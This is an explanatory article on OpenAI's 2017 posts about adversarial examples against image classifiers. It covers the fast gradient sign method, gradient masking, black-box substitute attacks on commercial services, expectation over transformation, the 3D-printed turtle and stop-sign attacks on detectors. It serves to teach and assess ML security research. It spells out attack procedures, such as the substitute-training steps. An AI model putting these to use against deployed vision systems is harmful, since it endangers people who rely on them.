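# OpenAI's 2017 posts on adversarial examples and images that fool classifiers from many views

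## What is an adversarial example, and what did OpenAI's February 2017 post say?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine learning model make a mistake. Most of the famous ones are pictures. The attacker starts with a photograph that the model labels correctly and changes its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The model then mislabels it, often with high confidence. Spam filters, malware scanners and programs that play video games are also vulnerable to adversarial examples.

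In 2017 the AI company OpenAI published two posts about adversarial examples. The February post explained the problem and argued that the known defences fail. The July post showed a picture of a cat that a model kept mislabelling through zooms, rotations and shifts. Both posts drew on ideas that were already a few years old.

The model under attack is usually a *classifier*, which assigns one label to a whole image. It takes the image as a list of numbers (one brightness value per pixel, or three in colour) and outputs a probability for every possible label, say 99.9% "airplane" and 0.1% "cat". Anyone with a copy of the model can compute its *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the input most raises a chosen output. For the airplane picture, the gradient of "cat" shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the probability of "cat", and how strongly. The *perturbation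 budget*, ε, is the most that the attacker may change any pixel. An attacker may accept any wrong label or aim for a particular one, called the *target class*. Adversarial examples also *transfer*, meaning that one made for a given model tends to fool others, including models whose internals the attacker has never had access to.

### One step along the gradient

The cheapest well-known attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced while at Google:

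$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, and J the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only its signs, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. This takes one pass of backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training. To make the model predict a chosen wrong class t, the attacker flips the sign of the step to lower the loss measured against t. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives that version as x′ = x − ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, t)).

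Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such a crude step works by considering a plain weighted sum. Suppose a model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average size m, the sum moves by εmn. The limit ε stays the same however many pixels the picture has, but the effect grows with n. A colour picture 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers. If ε is 0.007 and the average weight is 0.01, the sum moves by about 10.5, which in a simple logistic model multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by more than 30,000. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because the positive and negative changes to the sum mostly cancel out. Neural networks are not weighted sums, but their designers make them behave in nearly linear ways so that they are easy to train, and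 Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this is enough to make them vulnerable to the same attack.

The standard example is a photograph of a panda, from the opening figure of *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a one-step change with ε = 0.007, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the two pictures look identical. Goodfellow pointed out in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the change exists only in the 32-bit numbers fed to the network and is too small to alter the ordinary 8-bit image. Saving this panda as a normal picture file would therefore erase the attack, so the example alone is little evidence that signs or posters in the street could fool a classifier.

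Attacks like the one on the panda also worked on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One step with ε = 0.25 (on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white) made a simple linear classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A stronger neural network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Changes of this size are visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

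### Where the idea came from

Attacks on classifiers predate the term "adversarial example". Goodfellow (2016), in slides for a Berkeley course, began the timeline with work from 2004 on fooling spam filters. Gradient-based attacks on neural networks go back to Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first published in 2013. They altered a handwritten 3 so that a classifier took it for a 7, then attacked a more practical target, a detector of malicious PDF files. Deleting content from a PDF tends to break it, so they only added content. Adding five to ten keywords got malware past a linear detector almost every time. They also showed that an attacker without access to the detector could do nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 sample files.

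Biggio and colleagues also found that neural networks looked much harder to attack than the other detectors. They traced this to flat regions where the gradient is close to zero, which left the attack's search stuck. The attack made progress again when they added a term that pulled the malicious file towards resembling legitimate files.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" at the end of the same year in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used a slow general-purpose optimiser to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier give it a chosen wrong label. They found such changes for every image they tried, and published a row of altered photographs of different subjects that the AlexNet classifier labelled "ostrich". In tests on images of digits, a classifier was still 51% accurate when random noise made the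 digits hardly readable, while adversarial changes with about a sixteenth of the noise's standard deviation reduced accuracy to zero.

Szegedy and colleagues also measured transfer by making adversarial digits for each of six models and feeding them to the other five. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87.1% depending on the pair, so transfer is not automatic. Some transfer occurred even between models trained on entirely separate data, which rules out the idea that adversarial examples are quirks of one network. The 2014 paper added a one-step method fast enough to produce adversarial examples by the thousand.

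### The February post

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) is by Ian Goodfellow, Nicolas Papernot, Sandy Huang, Yan Duan, Pieter Abbeel and Jack Clark. OpenAI's page is dated 24 February 2017, but the post probably appeared earlier, since ike (2017) linked to it on the forum LessWrong on 17 February, under the same title. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, a companion piece by Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) with much of the same text, is dated 15 February.

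The post defines an adversarial example as an input "that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Szegedy's team had meant tiny, invisible changes to a correctly classified image, but the 2017 definition doesn't limit the size of the change, so it also covers a conspicuous sticker designed to cause an error. Goodfellow (2018), who says he coined the term while helping to write the Szegedy paper, noted that the field has no standard definition and that he prefers the one from the OpenAI post.

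The six authors gave the panda as their first example, followed by pictures that still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed. They then raised the possibility that an autonomous vehicle would mistake a stop sign altered with stickers or paint for a yield sign. Their source was *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), in which Papernot, Jha and colleagues altered a digital image of a stop sign and described the painted version only as conceivable.

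Readers who wanted to try this on their own models could use cleverhans, an open-source library that Goodfellow and Papernot had built. In *Breaking things is easy* (2016), they described it as a tool for benchmarking how vulnerable a model is. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) documents the fast gradient sign method as one of its attacks, with ε as a setting.

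### Attacks on game-playing programs

The newest evidence in the post came from reinforcement learning, where a program learns which action to take by trial and reward. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked networks that play four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Five of the post's six authors wrote this paper.

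They trained players with three algorithms. DQN estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate, while TRPO and A3C output probabilities over actions. For each game and algorithm, they kept at most three of the best players. They then used the fast gradient sign method to alter the screen images before the network received them, and averaged the score over ten games.

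An attacker with full access to the network could, in many cases, cut the score by half or more with changes limited to ε = 0.001 on the same 0-to-1 brightness scale. The altered frames are identical to the originals when converted to ordinary 8-bit images. The team also tried distributing the same total change differently. Concentrating it on a few pixels did the most damage, and in Pong the best such attack was to paint a fake ball below the real one. DQN players were the most vulnerable of the three kinds.

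In the second half of the study, the attacker had no access to the victim network and had to use adversarial examples made on another one. Attacks got weaker as the attacker knew less. Examples made on a player trained with the same algorithm as the victim worked better than examples made on a player trained with a different one. Even with a different algorithm, the attacks significantly lowered scores in most games, especially when larger changes to the frames were allowed. All of this assumes a powerful attacker who can edit the frames directly.

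DQN outputs only its single best action, so a tiny change to the screen almost never changes the output, and the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. This did not protect it from attack, because Huang and colleagues converted the network's reward estimates into probabilities to compute the attack, without changing the player itself.

### Gradient masking

The longest argument in the February post is about this kind of false protection, which Papernot and colleagues called *gradient masking*. Such defences hide useful gradients from the attacker without correcting the model's mistakes. OpenAI explained the idea with a thought experiment.

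Most attacks start from a picture, say of an airplane, test which small changes raise the probability of "cat", and change the picture that way. If the defender makes the model output only the word "airplane", with no probabilities, a small change to the picture leaves the output unchanged. The gradient is then zero, so the attacker can't tell how to change the picture.

But the switch doesn't change the label the model gives any picture, so it still calls an altered airplane a cat if it did before. The defender has only removed information that helped attackers find these errors.

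An attacker who can send the defended model inputs and observe its labels can also train a *substitute*, a separate model that imitates the defended one and has ordinary gradients. The attacker then makes adversarial examples for the substitute, and because of transfer, many of them also fool the defended model.

This last step was more than a thought experiment, since Papernot and colleagues had done it against commercial services. Their procedure needs very little to begin with:

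1. Collect a small set of inputs, such as 150 handwritten digits, and ask the target model to label them.
2. Train a substitute on those labels.
3. Make new inputs by moving each existing one a short step in the direction where the substitute's output changes most, and ask the target to label those as well.
4. Retrain on the enlarged set and repeat, then attack the substitute with the fast gradient sign method.

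A digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind mislabelled 84.24% of the resulting images. The substitute was only 81.2% accurate on digits where the target scored about 95%, but the attack only needs the two models' boundaries between labels to run in roughly the same places. When the team started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the rate was still 78.72%. With 800 queries to each, the attack made a model hosted by Amazon mislabel 96.19% of the images and one hosted by Google mislabel 88.94%. These figures come from simple digits and a large ε of 0.3, so they are the upper range of what a careful attacker could expect on photographs.

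The post took its diagram of the attack from *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), which states that an attacker can use transfer to get past any defence that disrupts the search for adversarial examples but leaves the wrong predictions in place. Masking also continues to occur by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes models for reading marked ballots whose outputs were so confident that the computer's arithmetic rounded the gradients to zero. A modified loss function made the attack work again.

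### The verdict on two defences

OpenAI judged that general-purpose methods for making models more robust, such as weight decay and dropout, offered no practical protection against adversarial examples. Two specialised defences had done better.

*Adversarial training* means generating adversarial examples throughout training and teaching the model their correct labels. In the 2014 experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, it cut the error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

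*Defensive distillation* trains two models in sequence. The first learns from hard labels (this is a dog). The second, usually of the same design, learns from the first one's probabilities (95% dog), which makes its outputs change more gently around the training images. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that attack success fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on small colour photographs. They credited the improvement to gradients shrinking by a factor of up to 10³⁰. In hindsight, that number is a warning sign, because such small gradients make adversarial examples hard to search for but don't necessarily remove them.

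The February post concluded that both defences perform gradient masking by accident. Adversarial examples made on another model often succeed where a direct attack fails, which suggests that the training flattened the model's response to small input changes more than it corrected the model's errors. The evidence of gradient masking is good for distillation. Papernot's team found that the fast gradient sign method failed when used directly on distilled models, but succeeded at every setting of the defence they tried when they made the examples on a substitute model.

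For adversarial training the case is weaker than the post makes it sound. The same black-box paper tested it on digits, and the result depended on the budget used in training:

| ε in training | ε of the attack | Success of direct attack | Success through a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

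The first two rows show masking, because attacking through a substitute works much better than attacking directly. The last two rows, which use the larger training budget, do not show it. The substitute barely helped there, and in the final row it did worse than the direct attack. Papernot and colleagues drew this distinction and concluded that defending against larger changes was more promising. The post, which lists Papernot and Goodfellow among its authors, does not mention the distinction.

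The companion piece explains more clearly a separate criticism of adversarial training. Developers usually trained models against one-step attacks, which take little computation, and the models then resisted new one-step attacks. But an attacker who used more computing time to take many small steps usually still succeeded. Goodfellow and Papernot compared the situation to a game of whack-a-mole.

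### Why defence is hard

One of the three reasons OpenAI gave is the lack of theory. An adversarial example is the solution to an optimisation problem. For neural networks, that problem is non-linear and non-convex, so it can have many separate low points and no known quick way to find the lowest. Without good tools to describe the solutions, nobody can prove that a given defence rules them out.

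Adversarial examples are also hard to defend against because a defended model has to give a good answer on every input an attacker might construct, while ordinary models only work well on the small fraction of possible inputs they usually receive. Even for a grey digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible inputs.

The remaining reason is that no defence the authors had tested was adaptive. Each blocked one kind of attack but left another open to an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs an attack around it. Goodfellow and Papernot cited differential privacy as an example of what success would look like. This technique limits what anyone can learn about an individual from a computation's output, and its guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows or can do. They did not know whether a comparable guarantee was possible for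 adversarial examples.

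## How did the July 2017 post make one image that fools a classifier from many views?

Most of the attacks so far assume that the attacker can give the model exact pixel values. Printing and photographing an image changes those values, because the printer shifts the colours, the lens blurs the picture, and the size and angle differ a little in every shot. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes an experiment on this problem, which produced the photographed pictures in OpenAI's February post.

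### Printing the attack and photographing it

Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a Google classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They printed altered pictures next to the originals on an office printer, then photographed the pages in ordinary indoor light with a hand-held phone pointed roughly straight at the page. QR codes in the corners of each page let a program find the pictures, straighten them and crop them to their original size. This was a fair test of printing and camera noise but a weak test of viewpoint, because the program undid most of any tilt.

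"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" compared the one-step fast gradient sign method with two methods that take many small steps. The basic iterative method repeats the fast step, and any wrong label counts as success. The least-likely class method steps towards the label to which the model gives the lowest probability for the picture, which rules out uninteresting mistakes such as confusing two breeds of sled dog.

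To measure what the camera did, they defined the *destruction rate*. Take the pictures that the classifier labels correctly when clean and wrongly when altered. The destruction rate is the share of them that it labels correctly again after a transformation, here printing and photographing. With ε = 16 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and 102 randomly chosen pictures per method, the results were:

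| Method | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photos of them | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

In the fast-method test, accuracy on photos of the clean pictures was 79.8%, so the attack still lowered accuracy a lot when the pictures were printed and photographed. The least-likely-class method worked almost perfectly on digital images but was the least effective of the three methods on photos.

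Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the subtlety of the iterative methods' changes. The fast method changes every pixel by the full allowed amount in one step, which leaves a coarse pattern. The iterative methods adjust the pixels repeatedly, and the attack comes to depend on how the changes to individual pixels fit together. Blur mixes neighbouring pixels, so it removes a pattern that alternates between brighter and darker from one pixel to the next but leaves broad patches.

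A further test supports this explanation. The team picked only pictures on which the attack had already worked digitally, with the model at least 80% confident in its wrong answer, as an attacker naturally would. This made the fast method more effective, and accuracy on the photos fell to 5.1%. It made the least-likely-class method less effective, and the destruction rate rose to 87.5%. The very high confidence seems to have come from changes so subtle that photographing the pictures destroyed them. In simulations on 1,000 pictures, altering the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative attacks, while blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the iterative ones.

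None of these attacks accounted for the camera. Kurakin and colleagues therefore called their success rates a lower bound, and expected an attacker who modelled the printing and photographing while making the picture to succeed more often.

### A zoom of 0.2%

In the July post, *Robust adversarial inputs*, Athalye (2017) addressed changes in viewpoint, the part of the problem that the QR codes had hidden. The post responded to a University of Illinois paper from the week before, which had argued that self-driving cars would be hard to trick because they see things from many distances and angles.

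Athalye partly agreed, since ordinary attacks are fragile. The post includes a photo of a tabby cat with a standard adversarial change that makes Inception v3 label it "desktop computer". Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 makes "tabby cat" the top label again. Inception v3 takes pictures 299 pixels wide, so this zoom moves the pixels at the edge by about a third of a pixel and those near the centre by less. Anyone holding a phone would move the picture more than that.

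The post introduced a more robust attack on the same cat photo. A single altered image stays mislabelled at every zoom level in a chosen range. Images from a later version also stay mislabelled under random rotations, shifts, noise and brightness changes. The method became known as *expectation over transformation* (EOT). Athalye and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described it in detail in a paper released a week after the post. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) expanded that paper with new experiments under the same title, *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*.

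### Optimising for the average view

EOT starts from projected gradient descent (PGD), which made the fragile cat. PGD repeats two operations on the altered picture x′:

1. Move x′ a small step along the gradient of log P(t | x′), the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target class t.
2. Wherever a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, put it back to the limit.

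This finds a picture that works from exactly one view. In EOT the attacker first chooses a range G of transformations, such as all zooms between 1x and 5x, and then looks for the picture that does best on average over that range:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G}\left[\log P(t \mid g(x'))\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here g is a randomly drawn transformation, g(x′) is the transformed image that the classifier receives, and 𝔼 is the average over all draws. The condition on the right is the perturbation budget, as before.

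To run PGD on this, the attacker needs the gradient of an average. For a list of N views, the average is a sum of N terms divided by N. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so the gradient of the average is the average of the N gradients. The same holds for a continuous range, because the attacker fixes the range in advance and it doesn't shift as the picture changes:

$$\nabla_{x'} \, \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G}\left[\log P(t \mid g(x'))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G}\left[\nabla_{x'} \log P(t \mid g(x'))\right]$$

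The computer uses the chain rule to calculate each gradient in the average. It works backwards through the classifier to the transformed picture, then through the transformation to the original pixels. This requires transformations with usable derivatives. Zooms and rotations have them because every pixel they produce is a weighted mix of pixels in the original.

There are infinitely many zooms between 1x and 5x, so the attacker can't compute the average exactly. Instead, at each step, the attacker averages the gradients for a few random transformations and adjusts the picture accordingly. Each step uses a new random sample, so the errors mostly cancel across steps. Neural networks are trained the same way, with small random batches of images instead of random views. The July post describes the same computation as an attack on a large collection of classifiers that each rescale the picture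 at random before labelling it.

### A toy case with two views

A made-up example with two pixels shows what averaging does. The attacker can change the pixels by amounts a and b, and the target class wins a view when its margin is positive:

- View A: margin = −1 + 4a + b
- View B: margin = −1 + a − 4b

Raising a helps the attack in both views, but raising b helps in view A and hurts in view B. The gradient for A is (4, 1), the gradient for B is (1, −4), and their average is (2.5, −1.5). An attacker who uses only A's gradient therefore raises b, while one who uses the average lowers it.

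| Budget | Tuned for | a, b | Margin in A | Margin in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A alone | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| 0.5 | the average | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | A alone | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.75 |
| 0.25 | the average | 0.25, −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

With a budget of 0.5, the attacker accepts a smaller margin in A and fools the classifier in both views. With 0.25, the attacker can fool it in either view but not both, because even with a at its maximum, A requires b above zero and B requires b below about −0.19. Fooling the classifier in either view alone takes a budget of just over 0.2, and fooling it in both takes just over 0.29. So more views require a larger budget, unless the same changes work for all of them.

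An EOT image can also fail from some angles even if it does well on average over its range of views. For example, with a budget of 0.3, optimizing the average leads to (0.3, −0.3), which fails from view A by 0.1, although (0.3, −0.19) would narrowly succeed from both views.

### The first experiments

In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, Athalye attacks Inception v3 with code that readers can download. Ordinary PGD took 100 steps to make the classifier label a picture of a cat "guacamole", with a budget of 2/255 on the 0-to-1 scale. Rotating the picture by 22.5 degrees undid the attack. Athalye then ran 300 steps, averaging over ten random rotations of up to 45 degrees either way at each step, and got a picture that was labeled "guacamole" across the whole range. This attack used a budget of 8/255, four times as large. The guide doesn't include a run of the averaged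 attack at 2/255, so it doesn't show how much of the increase was necessary.

In the July post, Athalye used random zooms in the same way. Even when Athalye changed only the pixels of the cat, one altered picture fooled the classifier at every desired scale.

Drawing the zoom levels at random matters because any zoom in the range may come up at the next step, so no size is permanently left out. If an attacker averaged over five fixed zoom levels instead, the picture would be tuned only for those five sizes. After the failure at 1.002, there is little reason to expect the attack to carry over to the sizes in between.

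The July post shows only the one cat and gives no success rates, so its evidence was a demonstration and not a measurement.

### A thousand pictures, a turtle and a baseball

For the 2018 version of the paper, Athalye and colleagues tested the method on the first 1,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set, instead of relying on a single picture of a cat. They gave each picture a random target class and made one EOT picture from it. They then tested every EOT picture under 1,000 new random transformations that combined zooms from 0.9x to 1.4x, rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way, shifts, noise and small changes of brightness. On average, the classifier gave the target label 96.4% of the time and the correct one 0.9% of the time. It labelled the unaltered pictures correctly 70.0% of the time under the same transformations.

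They had also replaced the hard limit on each pixel with a penalty for visible change:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G}\left[\log P(t \mid g(x')) - \lambda \,\|\text{LAB}(g(x')) - \text{LAB}(g(x))\|_2\right]$$

LAB encodes colours so that the distance between two of them roughly matches how different they look to people, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to appearance. The penalty compares the pictures after the transformation. This matters for solid objects because the attacker controls the paint, but the camera captures only a view of it.

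For such objects, the transformation is drawing a 3D model from some angle. Once the pose and lighting are fixed, each pixel on the screen is, as with a zoom, a weighted mix of pixels in the object's surface pattern, plus a constant. The team modified a 3D renderer to output these weights and computed gradients through them. They averaged over 40 poses per step, reusing up to 32 from the previous step to save time.

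The simulated tests used ten 3D models, including a barrel, a sofa and a taxi, with 20 random target classes for each. The average success rate was 83.4%, but it varied far more than it did for flat pictures and was low for some objects.

They then had a turtle and a baseball 3D-printed in colour. The printer reproduced colours poorly and not the same way twice, so they added random colour errors to the range of transformations, together with camera noise and lighting from half to double the normal strength. Here is how Inception v3 labelled 100 photos of each object:

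| Object | Target class | Photos given the target label | Photos given another wrong label | Photos labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | rifle | 82 | 16 | 2 |
| Baseball | espresso | 59 | 31 | 10 |

The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. When it didn't give the altered prints the target label, it often chose a similar label, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball.

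The counts in the table are a better guide than the stronger claim that made the turtle famous. In its announcement, *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), the team's research group, labsix, wrote that the turtle was classified as a rifle "at every viewpoint" and the baseball as an espresso at every angle. Even the counts come from photos the team took while walking around the objects, which are not a random sample of views.

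### What the attacker needs

EOT uses the classifier's gradients, so the attacker needs a full copy of the model. An attacker without one may still be able to fool the classifier with an image made using a different model. Kurakin and colleagues showed that some of their printed pictures also fooled a phone app that used a different model, though they gave no success rate. All the EOT results above come from testing images on the same Inception v3 model they were optimised against.

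The attacker also has to guess the views in advance. Athalye and colleagues say the method guarantees nothing outside the chosen range. A wide range is safer but requires a more visible change, as in the toy case. They note that an image needs a smaller change to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees than to withstand rotation, shifting and rescaling together. No image can stay adversarial under a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

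Later researchers treat the range as a setting to tune. *AdvScene* (2026), an evaluation of adversarial patches (conspicuous printed images that an attacker adds to a scene), compares four strengths of EOT, from none to "very strong". The weak setting uses rotations of up to 5 degrees and four random views per step, while the default uses rotations of up to 20 degrees and eight views. According to *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), most patch-making software has included an EOT step since the early work on patches.

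### A cat that looks a little like a computer

The alterations to the robust cat are larger than the panda's, which was too small to save in a normal picture file. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) reprinted the cat from the July work and observed that it contains features that look computer-like to people. Athalye and colleagues acknowledged that some of their pictures have noticeable changes, and required only that people could still identify the original object.

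This fits with how EOT works. Zooming and rotation destroy fine patterns, so the optimiser has to rely on larger shapes. Shapes that lead a classifier to answer "computer" from many views may well suggest a computer to people too.

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether such alterations also influence people. They altered pictures to fool ten classifiers at once, each with an added layer that imitates the blur at the edge of human vision. They then showed the pictures to 38 people for about a sixteenth of a second and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. To check that any effect didn't come just from degrading the picture, they also showed pictures with the alteration, but not the picture itself, flipped upside down. In another condition, neither label was right, and they tested whether the alteration swayed people's guesses when, for example, an airplane was altered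 towards "dog".

The alterations influenced people's choices. They were large enough to notice, and the team chose them so that someone with unlimited time would still name the object correctly. Google DeepMind (2024) reported further experiments in which adversarial changes systematically influenced human judgements.

Although "desktop computer" is still the wrong label for a cat, this evidence weakens the idea that the classifier is responding to noise that means nothing to anyone, at least for attacks that work from many views.

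### Was EOT the first method of its kind?

Athalye and colleagues call EOT the first algorithm to produce adversarial examples that work over an entire range of transformations. Whether that is true depends on how strictly one reads "entire range", since the central technique had already been published.

*Accessorize to a Crime*, published by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues in October 2016, described printed eyeglass frames that fool face recognition, using what amounts to EOT on a small scale. At every gradient step, the researchers randomly moved the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, so that the attack would still work if the glasses slipped on the nose. They also summed the loss over a set of photos of the wearer to cover small changes of pose and expression. The printed frames cost about 22 cents. Face recognition identified one male author wearing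 them as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of his photos, but identified another author as the actor Clive Owen in only 16.13%. All the photos were taken from a fixed distance, and the wearers kept a neutral expression.

The other closely related paper, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, appeared on 27 July 2017, three days after Athalye and Sutskever's. In it, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) averaged the loss over real photos of a road sign from different distances and angles. They also claimed to be first, in their case at making perturbations of road signs that keep working when the distance and angle change, and described Athalye and Sutskever's work as concurrent and independent.

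Athalye and colleagues had a fair reply to both. Sharif's team worked with faces seen from the front, and Evtimov's method needs a new set of photos for every object. With EOT, the attacker specifies the transformations instead of photographing them, and can use any differentiable ones, including the rendering of a 3D object. Their claim to have made the first 3D-printed adversarial objects that work from many sides is therefore stronger than their claim to the averaging idea. Later work also builds most directly on the 3D objects. *Tex3D* (2026) describes optimising adversarial surface patterns for 3D objects, with random poses, distances and lighting at each step, to make robot-control models fail at their tasks.

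## Could such images fool a self-driving car?

OpenAI wrote its July post in response to *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, a paper that Jiajun Lu, Hussein Sibai, Evan Fabry and David Forsyth of the University of Illinois had released on 12 July 2017. They argued that an altered stop sign would fool an approaching car's software from only a few distances and angles, so the car could take a majority vote over recent video frames and still stop.

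### The Illinois experiments

The team tested this on YOLO, an *object detector*. A detector draws a box around each object in a scene and labels it, so it is closer to what a car needs than a classifier is. They photographed stop signs from a car, cropped 100 of the photos to the sign, and altered each with three existing attacks: the fast gradient sign method, its iterative version, and L-BFGS, the slow optimiser from Szegedy's 2013 paper. They allowed large changes, with ε = 51 on the 0-to-255 scale. Then they printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, to imitate a full-sized sign a few metres from a car.

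| Printed signs | Found at 0.5 m | Found at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| Fast | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| Iterative | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |

The iterative attack worked best at close range, but moving the camera back by a metre undid most of it.

The team also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, running YOLO on two frames per second. YOLO misidentified one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in all the others. Lu and colleagues attributed even those two results to low resolution and the detector's ordinary mistakes.

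The figures for 1.5 metres are weak evidence. YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered signs at that distance, so there were few left for an attack to hide. The destruction rates are also consistent with counting only the signs whose unaltered print YOLO found at the same distance. If they were counted that way, the 86% is 24 signs out of 28.

Distance didn't always weaken the attack, either. The team altered another 30 signs to fool a traffic-sign classifier and showed the prints to YOLO. At 0.5 metres, YOLO found 47% of the signs altered with the fast method and 67% of the unaltered prints. At 1.5 metres, it found 7% and 30%. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fast method's patterns were coarser and so survived better at a distance. This is a problem for the majority vote, which they expected to start with a run of correct frames while the car was still far away.

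Their attack on the detector was crude too. It pushed all of YOLO's outputs towards zero, including the coordinates of the boxes, instead of lowering only the score for "stop sign", and they conceded that this was "not an ideal method". None of the three attacks took changing views into account. The experiments therefore show only that attacks designed for one view often fail from others, which is a much weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. They also asked whether anyone could make an example that works from most views, and wrote that if not, adversarial examples might turn out to be a curiosity.

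### Classifiers and detectors

OpenAI's cat answered that question for classifiers, but the July post did not attack a detector, let alone a car.

The Illinois team argued this point further in October 2017, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. A road-sign classifier receives a picture that is nearly all sign, but a detector has to choose its own boxes. It places them imprecisely, so the sign may be off-centre or an odd size when the detector labels it. An adversarial pattern has to keep working despite those variations as well as the movement of the car.

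Their evidence came from the altered stop signs that Evtimov's team had made that summer. Those signs had fooled classifiers that received close crops, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Lu and colleagues ran YOLO and a second detector, Faster R-CNN, on Evtimov's own videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. They suspected that cropping every picture to the edge of the sign had removed most of the effect of distance and angle. This is good evidence that those particular signs don't fool detectors, but Evtimov's team hadn't designed them to. Lu and colleagues said only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that could fool a detector.

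Two months later, three of the four did it themselves. For *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), Lu, Sibai and Fabry filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each. Using the frames from 12 of the videos, they optimised a single pattern to lower the average "stop sign" score from Faster R-CNN. This is close to EOT, with real footage in place of random transformations. They printed three patterns, stuck each onto a real sign and drove past, with an unaltered sign nearby for comparison:

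| Pattern | Frames in which Faster R-CNN found the altered sign | Frames in which it found the unaltered sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| 2 | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| 3 | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

Only the third pattern, which changed the sign drastically, made a clear difference, and its success depended on the background. When a brighter print of the sign had trees behind it, Faster R-CNN detected the sign in 1 of 35 frames. When the same sign had sky behind it and the car was close, Faster R-CNN detected it in 22 of 24, so a car would probably have detected the sign, though perhaps late. The patterns also fooled YOLO, but less reliably. When Lu and colleagues confined the changes to a small area, as a sticker would, the attack on stop signs worked only occasionally.

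Other researchers soon had more success. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, made a detector miss a stop sign by covering the sign with a poster or adding stickers to it. They also made inconspicuous stickers that caused a detector to detect stop signs where there were none. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, fooled Faster R-CNN with changes they called overt, meaning that a person would probably notice them but still read the sign correctly.

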